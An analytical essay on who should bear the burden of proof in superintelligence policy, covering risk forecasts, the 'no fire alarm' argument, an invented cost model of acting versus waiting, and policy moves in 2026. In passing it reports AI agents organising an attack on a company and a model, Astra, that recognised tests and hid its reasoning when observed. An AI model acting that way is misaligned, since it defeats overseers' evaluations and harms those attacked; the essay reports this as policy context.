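To put the maxim in numbers, suppose someone starts by giving a claim one chance in 1,000. To raise that to 50%, they need evidence about 1,000 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence only ten times as likely raises it to about 1%. That is far too low to justify believing the claim, but it may be high enough to justify a precaution. If a precaution reliably prevents a loss and costs a hundredth as much as the loss, it is worth taking, on average, once the probability of the loss passes 1%.

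So the maxim is sound in inquiry, but it is little help in judging a policy until someone weighs the harm the policy would do. The review does this for the proposals of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, to make AI research a crime, and to destroy rogue data centres, by air strikes if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. The reviewer thinks this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. If a programme does three-tenths as much harm as the disaster it prevents, the disaster has to be at least 30% likely for the programme to be worthwhile, and the reviewer is right that this takes much better evidence than an audit would.

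The claim that superintelligence could arrive abruptly needs less support than the claim that it "inevitably" will. The reviewer also had to support the review's own claims that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are conventional software that engineers design and can interpret. But by 2026 developers were training models to act as agents and rewarding them for completing tasks, and hundreds of these agents had organised an attack on another company.

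### The demand for a mechanism

Klainerman writes that it is "up to those predicting an intelligence explosion to explain" how it would work. Present systems improve at objectives people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He thinks great changes in science don't come from moving faster inside an existing framework. He asks what score a training process could have raised to arrive at calculus, and what series of small improvements leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

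In inquiry, this is a reasonable thing to ask, because a prediction needs either observed cases or a mechanism to support it. Doctors could say that smoking causes lung cancer before they knew how, because they had counted the cases. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the prediction depends mostly on the mechanism. The growth models describe part of one, in which AI labour improves software and better software supplies more AI labour. They don't explain where new concepts would come from. If superintelligence needs a conceptual change that AI can't make, the loop would use up the improvements available within the existing framework and then stall until people made that change.

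Klainerman's examples prove less than they seem to, though. Natural selection had no score for calculus either, yet by favouring survival and reproduction it produced a species that invented it. Training may not do the same, but the lack of a score for a discovery doesn't rule that out. Klainerman also makes a forecast of his own, as he expects people to remain responsible, for the foreseeable future, for the improvements in AI that need new ideas. He bases this partly on human free will, bodily experience and an "irrepressible intuition of infinity", but doesn't explain why AI research needs any of them.

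Policy depends little on whether anyone can meet this demand. A regulator can ask a company how fast its models are improving without having a theory of how they might discover general relativity.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption to leave time to learn from mistakes, address the burden of proof in policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a theory or by a record of good judgement. Insurers have past cases. Astronomers who estimate the danger from asteroids have both cases and theory. They know from thousands of small impacts how quickly frequency falls with size, and they can use physics to calculate what size would ruin agriculture worldwide. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory.

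The rest is a matter of judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

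Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. This is correct for the case they describe, where the events cover all probabilities evenly, so very few are rare. But a test could use only rare events. If a forecaster gives 3% to each of 300 events whose true probability is 0.4%, about nine should happen if the forecasts are right, but only about one will. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

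Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify restrictions. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because those calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. This is defensible as a view about policy, but they also use it to decide which errors to look for. They give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but leave out reasons they might understate it as beyond their scope. This makes them more likely to find exaggeration than understatement.

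One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They accept that forecasts of nearer milestones can be useful, since these occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record. Claims about an abrupt arrival are therefore easier to assess than claims about extinction, as long as people check how the forecasts define their terms. In 2024 a forecasting site gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

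They also warn against a modern version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. The modern version treats extinction as an infinite loss, so any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. But Persuasion's critic suggests that holding AI back could also be an infinite loss, because it might deprive people of the tools to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic. If both choices risk an infinite loss, the calculation can't be used to decide between them.

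This is a good reason to put a finite value on the loss and to ignore probabilities that somebody has made up. It doesn't answer the people who are actually worried, because their probabilities aren't tiny. Common Dreams reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. A critic would have to object that nothing supports such a figure, and the same objection applies to a figure of 0.01%.

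### Putting the burden on the builders

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence that would shift the burden of proof to developers. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

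*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call. Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. He is half right, because the prohibition could be lifted once its conditions were met, as with the rule for new drugs. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, and nobody has said what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe before it is built. Experts don't agree that superintelligence is possible soon, let alone how to control it, so for now a requirement of broad consensus amounts to a ban.

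The evidence of public support is also weaker than the campaign suggests. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% support the current unregulated development, but not supporting that isn't quite the same as not wanting a race.

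A ban on building superintelligence also works best against people who are trying to build it. If superintelligence arrived by accident, a company could break the ban without knowing. To prevent that, a law would have to restrict something earlier and easier to measure, such as the size of training runs or the share of research that AI does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would partly do this by pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, in addition to banning superintelligence.

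Sanders asks, if leading scientists fear a catastrophe, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" Taken literally, that sets no limit on what we should give up to prevent it. At the other extreme, Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control AI. The second claim may well be right, but the first needs evidence as much as any prediction of doom does.

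### No agreed alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no clear sign of danger will come, which is an objection to the natural compromise of waiting for one before acting. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when they were coughing.

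Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish. Each of them tries to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought there would be signs that advanced AI was coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people would always be able to argue about what a given result meant.

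Experts might not see it coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later his own reactor sustained one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong, and he admits that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that the two situations feel the same to the forecaster. At a conference where a panel of AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured answers.

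His main prediction has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as signs people once proposed that human-level AI was near. AI has since managed all of them, and people never widely agreed that any of them was the sign.

The events of 2026 fit the argument less neatly, because some people acted on the warning signs while others were still arguing about what they meant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the field down. When the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according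 to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, and within 72 hours President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax".

The argument also doesn't establish when to start preparing. If every sign is arguable until the end, this was as true in 1960 as in 2017, and anyone who had stopped everything in 1960 would have been wrong for a very long time. The argument supports preparation that takes little effort or money at almost any date, but it doesn't help in deciding when to do something that takes a lot of either. One reader suggested that people agree on a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse the response. People respond to fire alarms partly because they practised doing so at school.

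### The evidence dilemma

Governments know the problem as the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote its second edition, published on February 3, 2026. According to the report, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks comes slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that nobody can always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little carries its own risks. The speed of AI progress is also uncertain. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the experts find it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

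Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations. They described the dilemma but did not shift the burden of proof.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but notes that policymakers can ask for things other than probabilities. For instance, a government could ask how good its warnings would have to be for waiting to make sense.

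### One decision in numbers

Take a danger that has a 2% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody takes a precaution, the loss is 1,000. The precaution costs 10 and prevents the whole loss, provided people take it in time. (All the figures are invented.)

Acting now costs 10 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is, a usable warning comes with probability *w*, and people then pay 10 for the precaution. Without a warning they lose 1,000. On average, waiting therefore costs

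0.02 × (10*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*))

If a usable warning comes 90% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 2.2, much lower than from acting. If it comes 20% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 16, higher than from acting. The two are equal when *w* is about 50%.

Whether a takeoff would be abrupt can matter as much as how likely a disaster is. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 2% can disagree about what to do because one expects years of visible trouble first and the other expects a takeoff within weeks.

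| Chance that the danger is real | Chance of a usable warning above which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | waiting is never dearer |
| 2% | 51% |
| 3% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 12% | 93% |

Under these assumptions, someone who agreed with the median forecasting specialist in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) would wait no matter how poor the warnings were. The median AI expert (3%) would wait only if they expected a usable warning at least two-thirds of the time.

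A warning is usable only if some sign appears, the people in charge accept it, and they have enough time left to respond. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, a usable warning comes 51% of the time, which is almost exactly the break-even point for a 2% danger. If superintelligence arrives unintentionally, there may be no sign. The people in charge may not accept a sign that does appear, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smoke-filled room, and an abrupt takeoff may leave them too little time to respond.

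The model leaves out a good deal, most importantly the chance that the precaution fails. If it worked only half the time, the expected loss from acting now would be 20, which is 10 for the precaution plus half of the original expected loss of 20. Waiting would never have a higher expected loss, even with no warning. The serious part of Smith's objection to slowing AI down is that the precaution might not work. He reckons that halving the rate of progress might move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe that AI safety research could keep up once the explosion began. If he is right, slowing down would only delay it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but neither he nor Smith has a measurement to support his view.

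False alarms also cause losses. If a warning came one time in five when there was no danger, and people acted on it, the average loss from waiting would rise by about 2. A precaution can also be dangerous in itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe this about restrictions on AI. Averages also don't show who bears each loss, and the people who bear the loss of 10 may not be the people who would suffer the loss of 1,000.

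### Where the burden lies in late 2026

In practice, companies may build and release what they like until somebody shows that it is harmful. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after researchers who tested it told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Under a rule like the one for drugs, the testers' conclusion would have kept Astra off the market.

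Rodriguez also points to OpenAI's 2025 change to its safety framework, which lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by carrying on, no matter what the others do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to producing evidence, but nothing in it stops them if the evidence is bad. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal checks, an outside auditor and a board review. Trump called the standards "morally binding", while Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes them as voluntary.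 Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable agreed in December: an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

A federal task force may recommend that laboratories be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter requires it to consider both this question and the effects of excessive regulation.

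Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports on automated AI research, because much of it could happen inside companies before outsiders notice it. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast software is improving, and incidents involving a company's internal systems. They would also show how each company divides its spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI labour. Researchers need that breakdown to estimate the returns parameter. Outside evaluators would test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as inspectors already do at American nuclear plants.

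Chan and colleagues also make proposals that would shift the burden of proof. Governments could make continued development depend on adequate safety measures, or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They recognise that a government could abuse this power, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. He also wants it to block the training or release of models that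 pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, so builders would have to make their case before going ahead with those models.

Six weeks is a short delay, though at the pace METR measured, time horizons grow by about 30% in that time. More tellingly, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The piece grants that the schedule probably did move, because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

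Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it can't. He supports the proposed risk reports and tests but asks who would audit the reports and what would happen to a company that failed. Without answers, a legal duty to report could leave the burden of proof in policy where it is now.

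Checking is also difficult. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the building rather than relying on satellites. METR's staff measured the speed of Anthropic's progress from within, though not very precisely.

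### Steps both sides could accept

The two sides disagree more about what to believe than about what to do first. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence. The reviewer in Reason accepts rules for cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. The critic in Persuasion would have experts approve powerful systems before release, which puts more of the burden on builders than the White House accord does. Incident reports, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers would also help against ordinary failures.

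The invented decision shows why better warnings appeal to people who assign different probabilities. Suppose some measure raised the chance of a usable warning from 20% to 90%. The table gives the loss from acting or waiting, whichever is smaller, before and after the change.

| Chance that the danger is real | With a 20% chance of warning | With a 90% chance of warning | What the better warning is worth |
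|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.0 (wait) | 0.5 (wait) | 3.5 |
| 2% | 10 (act) | 2.2 (wait) | 7.8 |
| 4% | 10 (act) | 4.4 (wait) | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10 (act) | 10 (act) | 0 |

A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.5% would not give up 10 for the precaution, but should give up as much as 3.5 for the warning. Someone who puts it at 2% should give up more than twice that for the warning. At 10%, the warning has no value, because the person would act now either way. This may explain why people such as Yudkowsky, who think that developers would fail at their only real attempt, see little value in more reporting, and why the proposal appeals to nearly everyone in between.

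Warnings are less useful if no response is ready. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, without waiting for an international agreement. One form of such regulation would keep today's default until some measurement passed an agreed level, after which a company would have to show that it could proceed safely. Sceptics would give up nothing unless that level was passed, and believers could get the rule adopted without first winning the whole argument.

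Both sides would have to name the sign beforehand, which Yudkowsky's panel found very hard, and someone outside the company would have to judge whether it had appeared. Anthropic already has such a sign, its warning threshold for AI-driven speed-up. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but METR thought it might have.
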